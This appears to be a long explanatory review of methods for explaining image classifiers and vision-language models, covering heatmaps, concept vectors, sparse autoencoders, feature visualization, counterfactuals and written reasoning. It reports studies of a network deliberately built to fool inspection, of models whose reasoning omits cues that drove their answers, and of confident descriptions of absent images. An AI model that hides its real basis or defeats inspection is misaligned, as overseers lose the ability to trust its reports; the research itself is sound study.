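| Heat in the chest (*E*) alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding *E* | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The transformer's heatmaps were no more useful, and the results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site. Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test for both models, so the maps did depend on the networks. LIME and SHAP, tested on smaller samples, did no better.

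Adding the heatmaps made the warnings worse in Hanoi because the meaning of *E* had reversed. At the training hospital, among reports of similar confidence, those with more heat in the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the warning system learned to treat heat in the chest as a sign of error, but in Hanoi it was a sign that the report was right. This happened only with the convolutional network, and Chapagai and colleagues think the mix of cases explains much of it. For example, heatmaps for reports of an enlarged heart nearly always show a lot of heat in the chest. If such reports are mostly right at one hospital and mostly wrong at another, heat in the chest will be associated with correct reports at the first and errors at the second, even if it doesn't help tell right from wrong reports of any single finding. For single findings, *E* was close to uninformative, with a median of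 0.51 at the training hospital and 0.53 in Hanoi.

The convolutional network's confidence was a modest guide to which of its reports were correct, but a steadier one than the heat in the chest. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the network's reports were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most heat in the chest reduced it to 50.3 per cent. At the training hospital, selecting by heat was slightly worse than keeping every report.

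*E* is a crude measure because it credits a map for heat anywhere in the chest. A radiologist might notice heat on the wrong lobe, but the study did not test radiologists. Some results counted as errors at the training hospital may have been correct, because software had extracted the labels there from written reports. But the labels at Stanford and in Hanoi came from panels of radiologists, and the heatmaps didn't help there either.

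The heatmaps did contain some information about findings that the convolutional network missed. Maps for missed disease tended to have more heat in the chest than maps for cases where disease was truly absent, as one would expect when the evidence is real but the score falls just short of the threshold. However, the score itself already provides that information, and is a better indicator. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the warning system with labelled cases from Stanford, the heatmaps improved its detection of missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. They advise hospitals that have such cases to use them to reset the thresholds instead.

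## Explaining by concepts, examples and altered images

Heatmaps show at best which part of an image a model responded to, and researchers have built other kinds of tools to show what it responded to there. Some give a word, some show a picture, and some alter the image and record what happens to the output. Most need a person or a language model to interpret the result, and the interpretation can be wrong even when the calculation is exact.

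### Testing a concept that someone has named

An investigator who suspects that the glint of the foil caused the Kenwood alert can test this with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The investigator collects, say, a hundred pictures of glinting objects and a hundred pictures chosen at random, feeds them all to the network and records the numbers that one of its middle layers produces. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of numbers. The direction straight across this boundary, *v*, stands for "glint". For any picture of a gun, the software can work out how fast the gun score *S* would rise if the layer's numbers *h* moved slightly in that direction:

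sensitivity = (∂*S*/∂*h*) · *v*

The TCAV score is the share of gun pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. Any two sets of pictures will produce some direction, so the investigator repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the glinting ones, and trusts the result only if the score for glint clearly differs from the scores for random pictures.

Like other gradients, the sensitivity can be close to zero when the score is already near its maximum. The direction *v* may also represent more than the concept it is named after. If most of the glinting pictures show metal in somebody's hand, *v* will partly represent hands.

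The investigator also has to think of testing for the glint, but a concept doesn't have to be visible to be tested. Someone could sort chest X-rays into two piles by the patients' recorded race, find the direction *v* that separates them and measure whether a disease score rises along it, even though radiologists can't see how the piles differ. This would address whether a network that contains information about race uses it to detect disease, a question Banerjee and colleagues left open. The answer would still be ambiguous, because *v* would also represent anything correlated with race in that collection, such as the view from which staff took the X-ray.

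### Splitting a network's activity into features

A sparse autoencoder produces candidate concepts without anyone suggesting them. Networks seem to pack more features into a layer than the layer has units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. The vision model describes each patch of an image with a list of numbers *e*. The autoencoder turns this into a longer list *z* and then tries to rebuild the original:

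*z* = σ(*We* + *b*)

*e* ≈ *Dz* + *c*

The function σ sets negative values to zero, though some versions keep only the largest values. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* so that the copy is close to the original while few entries of *z* are nonzero. Each entry is called a feature and has a number, such as 9948, but no name.

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments. For example, an engineer can set feature 9948 to zero, run the rest of the network on the altered numbers and see whether the output changes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports encouraging results for several types of vision model, including features that remained useful on pictures unlike the training data.

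People still want names for features, and a language model often supplies them. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They cut each picture into 16 pieces, and a captioning model described the textures, shapes and colours in each piece. A language model then received the captions from five of the pictures that activated a feature most, along with the feature's strength in each piece, and proposed a common concept. Next, it received captions from ten new pictures, five that activated the feature strongly and five chosen at random, and used the concept to predict the feature's strengths. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

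Chiaburu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and picture collection. The average scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43, although the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in the original numbers. In the plainest type of autoencoder, about half of all the features were active at once, too many for a short explanation. Other common measures of how interpretable the features are mostly did not agree with this score or with one another.

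Sixteen people also did the task for two features, looking at the pictures themselves. They and the language model mostly settled on "branches" for one feature and "water" for the other. The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88, and the people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 pictures, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62, but with so few pictures the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

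This is some support for automatically naming things like branches and water, which have obvious names, but not for naming a feature like the one that networks use to tell men's retinas from women's. A captioning model would describe an orange background with dark red vessels and leave out the pattern. The language model, working from that caption, would still give an answer, probably a vague one. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the most common words in its explanations were mostly generic, and they acknowledge that a low score may come from the captions or the language model as well as from the feature.

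People can supply the names instead. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with concepts that people have marked in pictures of birds and everyday scenes. This keeps a language model from inventing a name, but a feature that matches none of the marked concepts stays unnamed, and there may be many of these. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites earlier work on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, in which most of the extracted features responded only to pictures or only to text. *Sparse CLIP* gets more features that respond to both by encouraging sparsity during the original training.

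An engineer can test a feature without being able to name what it represents. Suppose that setting feature 9948 to zero would have prevented the Kenwood alert, and that the feature is strongly active in 300 labelled test frames, of which only 4 contain a gun. The feature is then a poor basis for an alert. A reviewer looking at the next alert can use this result only if the software shows how active the feature is.

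### Pictures that excite a unit

When words fail, software can draw what a unit responds to. This is called feature visualization. The program starts with random noise *x* and repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the unit's activity *a*:

*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*

where *η* is a small step. Left alone, this tends to produce something that looks like noise, so programmers add rules that favour smoother and more natural pictures. The results can be striking, with feathers or dogs' eyes repeated across a dreamlike background. A much simpler alternative is to show the real photographs that excite the unit most.

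*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic images with natural photographs as explanations of what a network's units respond to. Participants studied reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with natural photographs, and they answered almost four seconds faster with the photographs. Without references, they did little better than guessing. Experts did no better than lay people.

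Supporters of synthetic pictures reasonably argued that these might isolate what excites a unit, whereas photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the dog and so can't show which part matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering different parts of a photograph. Participants saw two copies, each with a square over a different place, and judged which one excited the unit more. They got 60 per cent right with no references, perhaps because covering the main object often reduces the response more. Synthetic references raised this to 67 per cent, but natural photographs did about as well, so the synthetic pictures gave no special insight into causes.

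A larger experiment suggests that people learn less from either kind of picture than these scores imply. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine networks on more than 1,900 people, who had to choose between the photographs that excited a unit most and least. With natural references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than one from almost a decade earlier. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activity instead of the top. Scores dropped steeply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99 in 100 others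 do. People had learned to recognise the rare pictures that excite the unit most, but very little about how it responds to others.

Better ways of generating these pictures may help. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 participants predicted units' responses more accurately from pictures made with a newer method, MACO, than from those made with the older method used in the experiments above. But in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues raise an objection that applies to any picture made by maximising a unit's activity.

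Researchers built a network to deceive the person inspecting it. One of its units responds to feathers in photographs, but the synthetic picture generated to show what the unit detects is of a doughnut. The researchers added a circuit with a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures as they are being generated, with 99.5 per cent accuracy. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the activity of the feather unit, and for a synthetic picture it passes on that of a doughnut unit. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly, from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small modification, the synthetic pictures could show anything, including the Mona Lisa. A company could in principle use this trick to get a network past a regulator.

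Most network developers have no such intention, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered network. If the synthetic picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats throughout the layers. In the first two thirds of the layers, the network's responses to synthetic pictures resembled its responses to photographs of the same class only about as much as its responses to photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only towards the last layers.

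They also proved that the peak of a function says very little about the rest of it. Take two functions on the numbers from 0 to 1:

*f*(*x*) = *x*¹⁰⁰

*g*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰

The functions *f* and *g* both rise steadily from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, so a person who is shown only the inputs with the lowest and highest values sees the same thing for both. But at *x* = 0.5, *f* is almost 0 and *g* is almost 1, and the person cannot even tell whether the value there is nearer the lowest or the highest. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem applies to neural networks in general, unless the person already knows a good deal about the function. They therefore recommend using synthetic pictures to suggest ideas about a network and other methods to confirm them.

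### Phrases from other patients' reports

A system can also explain its findings with text that people wrote about similar cases. *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about a chest X-ray with phrases from radiologists' reports on other patients. A language model first sorted the reports from 203,602 examinations at a Munich hospital under 19 headings, such as heart, fracture and chest drain. The vision model then learned to produce a separate list of numbers for each heading, as close as possible to the numbers that represent the matching phrase. For a new X-ray, the software takes the list for one heading and finds the stored phrases whose numbers are closest to it.

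A phrase can state the side, size and certainty of a finding, so it is easier to refute than a bare label. A radiologist who reads "small effusion on the left" and sees fluid on the right knows at once that something is wrong.

Six radiology residents rated the model's output on 200 X-rays, half from Munich and half from Stanford. Averaged over the headings, they judged the label correct in 83 per cent of cases, the map of where the model had responded in 85 per cent, and the three nearest phrases in 78 per cent. They judged the label correct least often for fractures, at 55 per cent. Two of the paper's authors, both senior radiologists, supervised the residents. The residents could see the model's answers, which may have made them more likely to agree. The study did not test whether the phrases help a doctor to catch an error.

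The residents judged the label, the map and the phrases correct more often when the label and the nearest phrase agreed than when the two conflicted. A conflict could therefore be a useful warning to reviewers, and a doctor can understand it without any knowledge of the network. Agreement is not independent confirmation, because the software computes both the label and the phrase from the same list of numbers.

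The phrases are much less useful for checking the basis of a finding. On the Stanford images, RadPRISM recognised a collapsed lung extremely well, with an AUC of 0.97, yet the hottest point of its map fell inside the radiologists' outline only 10 per cent of the time. Drexel and colleagues think that the model relied on context such as chest tubes, because the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung almost disappears at the resolution the model receives. If so, a doctor who read a correct retrieved phrase about a collapsed lung would not know that the model had based it on a chest tube. The residents accepted the map for this heading in 61 per cent of cases. They rated a different mix of X-rays by a looser standard, so the 61 and 10 per cent figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people are easily satisfied with a map.

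### Altering an image until the answer changes

A counterfactual image is a copy altered just enough to change the model's output. For the Kenwood alert, it might be the same frame with only the angle of the hand changed, so that the software no longer reports a gun. Making the smallest possible change to the pixels would produce an adversarial example, with changes that nobody can see. People would rarely think of such a change, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes how the counterfactuals people create differ from those that machines produce.

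To get visible changes, researchers use a generator *G*, a network that turns a list of numbers *w* into a realistic picture. The software first finds the *w* that best reproduces the original image. It then looks for a nearby list *w*′ that brings the score below the threshold:

*S*(*G*(*w*′)) < *t*

Because the generator has learned to make realistic pictures, small steps in *w* tend to change things like the width of a vessel or the shape of a shadow.

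*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* describes a version that changes one attribute at a time. The software finds the attributes that most affect a classifier's output and shows several images with each one increased or decreased. A panel of experts from different fields then suggests what each change is and why it might be associated with the diagnosis. The paper applies the method to eight tasks using photographs of the retina, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. One attribute associated with a prediction of low haemoglobin was eye make-up. This shows why the panel includes social scientists as well as medical experts, since eye doctors alone might have looked for a sign of anaemia in the eyelid.

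A realistic altered image can still mislead viewers about what changed the model's output. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) asked seven ophthalmologists to pick out the generated image from sets of three. This tests whether the image looks real, not whether the visible change altered the output. A generator might thicken a vessel and also add a faint texture, and the texture alone might change the output while everyone looks at the vessel. Someone can check by thickening only the vessel with ordinary editing software and running the model again.

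Altered images are easier to interpret when people chose the edit. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects one at a time from 307 scenes and compared how much each removal changed the descriptions given by models and by 227 people. Each person saw only one version of a scene, so they could not know what was missing. The experimenter already knows what was removed, such as a dog, and doesn't need a panel to identify the change. But this method can only remove things that people can point to and name.

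### Teaching people to read sex from a retina

The most complete attempt to teach people a pattern that only a network had found comes from the University of British Columbia. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues looked for what distinguishes men's retinas from women's, a difference that networks could detect but ophthalmologists could not. They used the explanation tools only to generate hypotheses, which they then tested on new photographs.

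They first trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes. It reached an AUC of 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another, far below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues achieved with hundreds of times more training data. Heatmaps highlighted mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, but they relied partly on guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the tests with scrambled networks, so they were weak evidence on their own. The researchers also used feature visualization, starting from real retinal photographs as well as from noise, and changed the photographs to look more male or more female to the network. The "male" versions repeatedly developed thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their discs had sharper edges, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

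The researchers drew 14 hypotheses from these pictures, such as that men's vessels have more branches. They measured each property in 100 new photographs, then tested nine of the hypotheses on another 400, where five held up. The table gives the difference between the sexes in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary, for these five and for two that failed.

| Property | In 100 photographs | In 400 photographs | Held up? |
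|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel junctions and endpoints in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker area around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

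All the differences shrank in the larger set. Without this second round, the researchers would have taught people to look for a larger disc.

The study then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial they saw a man's retina beside a woman's and had to pick the man's. Over 100 pairs the ophthalmologists averaged 51.6 per cent and the others 52.0 per cent, no better than guessing. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs, each followed by the right answer. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists averaged 65.9 per cent and the others 66.2 per cent, so years of examining retinas made no difference. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, in which novices matched professionals once told which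 feature to look at.

### A visible basis or a visible correlate

After training, people could judge sex from retinal photographs, which they could not do before, but it is less clear that they relied on the same features as the network. The preprint *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) argues that the differences they learned must be the ones the network uses, because the hypotheses came from the network alone. But the test that confirmed those hypotheses compared men's eyes with women's without involving the network, so it shows only that the differences exist. The link to the network rests on what the researchers saw in the altered photographs. Vessels that look thick in those photographs could mean that the network responds to vessel width or darkness, and that the number of branches merely tends to vary with them.

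Delavari and colleagues also note that the trained observers performed about as well as the network, which they consider consistent with people having absorbed everything it had learned. The two scores can be compared because an AUC is also the chance of ranking such a pair correctly. But similar scores can come from different cues. If a person and a network each get 66 pairs in 100 right, both will be right on about 44 pairs if their cues are unrelated and on nearly 66 if they use the same cue. The published comparison covers only the overall scores.

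The five properties may not fully explain people's accuracy. If the measurements follow the usual bell curve, choosing the retina with more junctions and endpoints would be right about 58 per cent of the time. Combining all five properties would give about 65 per cent if they were unrelated, but less in practice, because a vessel tree with more branches will almost always have more junctions too. People scored 66 per cent. They may have judged the vessels better than the measuring software did, the test photographs may have differed more than the 400 had, or people may have picked up some other cue during the 50 practice pairs. No group practised without first seeing the presentation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the network's cues contributed and how much people learned by themselves.

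Two further tests would use the network itself. The first would pair men and women whose retinas match on all five properties and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. If it falls to chance, the network relies on those properties or something closely tied to them. The second would lighten the area around the disc in a man's photograph, change nothing else and run the network again.

Even a perfect result would explain only this network, and stronger networks must be using something more. The model of Korot and colleagues, with an AUC of 0.93, did markedly worse when disease affected the fovea, which suggests that it uses information there. The one property of the fovea that Delavari and colleagues tested hardly differed between the sexes in the larger set. Ipek Oruç, who supervised the study, drew a similar conclusion from the trained observers' scores, telling VCHRI for *Novel AI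 model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) that further differences remain undiscovered.

A visible correlate can still help a reviewer to check whether a report is true, because the reviewer can look for it without relying on the network. How much it helps depends on the strength of both. Suppose a network ranks 97 pairs in 100 correctly, a trained person ranks 66 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 35 pairs in 100, and the network will be right in

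(0.97 × 0.34) / (0.97 × 0.34 + 0.03 × 0.66) ≈ 0.94

of those disagreements, so a reviewer who overruled it each time would nearly always be wrong. Against a network that ranks only 73 pairs in 100 correctly, the same person would be right in about 42 per cent of the disagreements, often enough to justify a second look.

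## Systems that describe in words what they see

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces a written answer, so a person can ask why it reported a gun. The answer might be that a dark object with a short barrel sticks out of a student's right hand. But the model produces this explanation the same way it produced the word "gun", and the explanation can be wrong even when the report is right.

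### From pixels to sentences

Most of these models have three parts: an image encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Google's Gemma 3. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each. The software averages these lists in blocks of 16, which leaves 256, and the connecting network converts each one into a visual token, the format in which the language model represents words. Shrinking a high-definition frame to this width would reduce a handgun 19 pixels wide to about nine. Each visual token covers a square 56 pixels wide, so the gun would usually share a token with the hand and part of a sleeve.

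The language model receives the visual tokens *v*, the question *q* and whatever it has written so far. From these it calculates a probability for every text token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next:

P(*t*ᵢ | *v*₁, …, *v*₂₅₆, *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

Training raises the probability of the words in a reference answer. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that the visual tokens don't count towards the training score. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the model therefore has no direct incentive to preserve the image content in those tokens. If a model can get the right words from the question alone, training doesn't penalize it for ignoring the image.

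When someone asks the model why it reported a gun, it calculates which words are likely to follow the question. It may mention a barrel because people who explain why they saw a gun tend to mention barrels. No step looks up which pixels raised the probability of "gun" in the original report. The explanation is therefore a second output. It may well have the same basis as the report, since both come from the same visual tokens, but only a test can show whether it does.

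An explanation can influence a model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer, because the model then calculates the answer partly from the explanation's words.

### A box, a description or a chain of reasoning

Some products link each claim to a marked region of the image, some give a plain description, and some write out a chain of reasoning that leads to the answer.

| What the person gets | Truth | Basis | Soundness | Misses |
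|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim with a marked region | Shows where to look | Suggests a region to cover up | Little help | No help outside the region |
| A description without a region | Helps after a search | Little help | Little help | May mention things that a detector has no label for |
| A chain of reasoning | Exposes steps that are visibly false | Suggests cues to test | Helps if it names a bad cue | Little help |

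A marked region is the easiest of these to check, but the answer may not depend on it. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, tested small models that cite video frames and boxes for each step of their reasoning. They blacked out the cited boxes and counted how many correct answers changed, then did the same with boxes of equal size elsewhere in the same frames. On one collection of videos, covering the cited boxes changed 2.2 times as many answers as covering the others. On a second collection, the ratio was only 1.1, although the boxes passed the usual check that they show what the text describes. Training for the second collection had taught the models to cite two frames of things that stay in view for most of the video, so other frames showed the same information. A reviewer who opened the cited frame would find the right object there and could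 wrongly conclude that the answer depended on that view of it.

Other models zoom in on part of a picture while they reason. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced the enlarged part with a wrong part of the same picture, and the accuracy of two such models hardly changed. Accuracy changed much more when they put mistakes into the written reasoning. They conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence. This slightly overstates the result, because the models still had the whole picture and the test shows only that they didn't need the enlargement. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) used the same benchmark but covered regions of the picture itself. Covering the regions that its model attended to most cut accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 per cent, while covering random regions cut it only to 77.7 per cent. So a model can point to regions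 that matter to its answer, but a reviewer can't tell whether a particular model does so just by looking at the region it marks.

### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

If a model's written reasoning accurately records how it reached an answer, it should mention any cue that changed the answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested this in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using questions such as which of two objects is nearer to the camera. They added a cue that favoured the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in another, and looked at the cases where the model's answer followed the cue. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint, and others were in the picture, such as a thicker outline around one object. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length named the cues far more often than the other models, which almost never did.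 But even the models trained this way named cues in the picture less often than cues in the text, and hardly ever mentioned the thicker outline.

The study also used two collections of photographs with built-in shortcuts. In the first, twelve models had to say whether a bird was a water bird or a land bird, and the background usually gave the answer away. One small model was right 93 per cent of the time when the background matched the bird and 34 per cent when it didn't. In their reasoning, the models gave the background as a reason at rates between 41 and 94 per cent. In the second collection, the models had to say whether a celebrity had blond hair, which was more common among the women than the men. One large model's accuracy fell from 92 to 82 per cent when hair colour and gender didn't follow this pattern. Eleven of the twelve models never gave gender as a reason, and the twelfth did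 so in about one case in a hundred.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it sounds reasonable. A model would then be more likely to mention using a lake to identify a duck than using a person's gender to decide that their hair is blond. If they are right, the text is least informative about unsound cues, which reviewers most need to know about.

A model can mention a misleading cue in its explanation and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on 50 scenes in which it had already named a polygon's colour correctly. When they added marks to the image that indicated a wrong colour, the model gave that colour in 44 scenes, and in 40 of these its explanation didn't mention the marks. When they also added a written hint for the same wrong colour, errors rose to 49, but only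 6 explanations mentioned neither cue. Someone who counted only the errors whose explanations mentioned no cue would think the model had improved. Most of the explanations cited the hint alone, and only 8 of the 49 mentioned the marks. Newer commercial models varied a good deal. On one set of questions, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 range followed misleading cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them, but on another set it never followed them.

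Someone who reads a model's reasoning may not be able to tell whether its answer came from the image or from the accompanying text. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* by having a second model read the reasoning. They gave the first model geometry problems shown entirely in an image, with a misleading hint in the text, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated answer B. When the second model was told that there might be a hint, it could often find signs of it in the long reasoning of models trained to reason. It did worse on these models when it only had to judge whether the answer came from the image or the text, because they had worked the hint into what looked like careful study of the diagram. Reviewers normally face the second task, since nobody tells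 them which cue to look for.

Sometimes a model's answer does depend partly on its written reasoning. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false sentence, for example about the colour of a bathroom wall, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested ten open models on questions about photographs that each model could answer unaided. The models were right 94 per cent of the time on average after a neutral sentence, and 50 per cent after a false one. After a false sentence, they did no better on questions they normally answered with near certainty (47.5 per cent on average). When a written description replaced the photograph, they overcame the false sentence 86 per cent of the time. With the photograph, the models' internal attention still went to the right object, but they almost never questioned the false sentence.

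The researchers planted these sentences, and models may treat their own errors differently. Even so, a reviewer who finds a false statement early in the reasoning has good reason to distrust the answer. Lyu and colleagues also found that further training on examples of recovery taught models to check such statements against the picture.

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody supplied

Even without an image, the wording of a question makes some descriptions more likely than others. A question about a chest X-ray, for example, makes "opacity in the left lower lobe" a fairly likely phrase. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from questions in 20 categories and sent only the text to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60 per cent of the time. With the extra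 instructions that researchers often add when testing models, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. It named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis.

The models also kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of visual understanding when they had no images. Guessing accounts for some of this, since on questions with four options, a model that scores 80 per cent with images would keep 31 per cent of that by guessing. Guessing can't explain the most extreme result, in which Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading vision-language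 models they compared it with, and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It had learned patterns in how people write such questions and answers, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

This shows that a detailed and correct description is weak evidence that a model used the image, though it doesn't prove that models ignore images they are given. Asadi and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing a model's answers with and without the image. If the model describes the same melanoma when the photograph is missing, the description came from the question.

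Developers can reduce mirages. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured mirage rates of 57 to 75 per cent in 14 models. Adding a separate check of whether the image fits the question cut the rate to about 6 or 7 per cent. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training models to refuse instead eliminated mirages on blank images. The remaining mirages came mostly from real images that were of the right kind but weren't the ones in question. A hospital that attached the wrong patient's X-ray could therefore still get a fluent answer about the right patient. The training also made the models refuse some valid images.

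### Right once and right sixteen times

Newer models perceive much better than older ones, but still not consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86 per cent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 per cent.

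That model was right 97.8 per cent of the time on single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have managed 16 in a row only

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

or 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on particular questions, which it got wrong every time. A reviewer who tested one of its answers by asking the same question again would nearly always get the same answer back, right or wrong. Rewording helps more. In most of the families where the leading models failed at all, they failed on only one of the four questions.

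Asking a different model is of limited use because models tend to fail on the same pictures. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that, in its first round of tests, all eight models failed the same 16 per cent of its 2,876 perception questions on all three attempts.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in the exam. Most were misjudged positions or directions and wrong counts. Longer reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Cutting the reasoning effort of one Gemini 4 model lowered its consistency score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks. Longer reasoning is therefore not a sign that the model has examined the picture more carefully.

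The exam exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. People averaged 90.8 per cent on the original question from each family. The gap between models and people was much wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), which tested tasks that require repeated looking, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. The best model solved 10.6 per cent of them, compared with 96.1 per cent for people. Developers have released stronger models since, but the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on a description to find what a system missed, because searching a crowded frame also takes repeated looking.

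### How the text affects readers

People who can't see the picture have only the text to go on. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, looked for ways to help them, with blind users and people working with robots in mind. They scored each explanation in two ways. For visual fidelity, one model turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture, and another model with access to the picture answered them. The score is the share of answers that were "yes". Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other options:

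contrastiveness = P(explanation supports the chosen answer) / Σ P(explanation supports each option)

In one example, a model asked what time of day a photograph showed wrongly chose noon instead of afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock on a building, but not the time it showed, and shadows that suggested a high sun. Half of these visual details matched the photograph. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72, so its contrastiveness was only 0.57. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.57 gives about 0.29, a low score that suggests the answer was wrong.

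He and colleagues recruited 30 participants for each version of the study and each of two sets of 100 questions. Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then judged whether the answer was correct or said they were unsure. On the first set, adding the product of the two scores to the explanation raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Both figures exclude "unsure" responses.

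The participants seem to have used the scores simply as a measure of confidence. When He and colleagues relabelled the same numbers as general "AI confidence", people did about equally well. The gain also depended on the second model's interpretation of the picture, and that model can also make perceptual errors. So the scores helped people decide whether to believe an answer, but a machine still did the checking.

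People can miss faults in an explanation even when they have the picture. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short social scenario, a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. There were 400 scenarios, each with a correct and an incorrect verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the wording from hesitant to confident. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

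| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
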